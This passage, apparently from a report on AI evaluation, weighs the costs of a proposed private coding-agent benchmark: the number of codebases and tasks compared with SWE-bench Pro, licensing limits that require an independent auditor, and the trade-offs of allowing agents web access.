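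The design is expensive because the institute would need 75 codebases and 1,125 tasks over eight quarters, compared with 18 codebases and 276 tasks in SWE-bench Pro's commercial set. Outsiders couldn't repeat the test while the tasks were in use, and many of the licences would probably forbid publishing them afterwards, so an independent auditor would have to check the tests and reference solutions.

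The institute would also give up measuring how well agents use the web. It could allow web access on a sample of the tasks, since no fixes for them would be online, but the agent's searches might reveal parts of the private code. And the results would apply mainly to companies willing to license their software.
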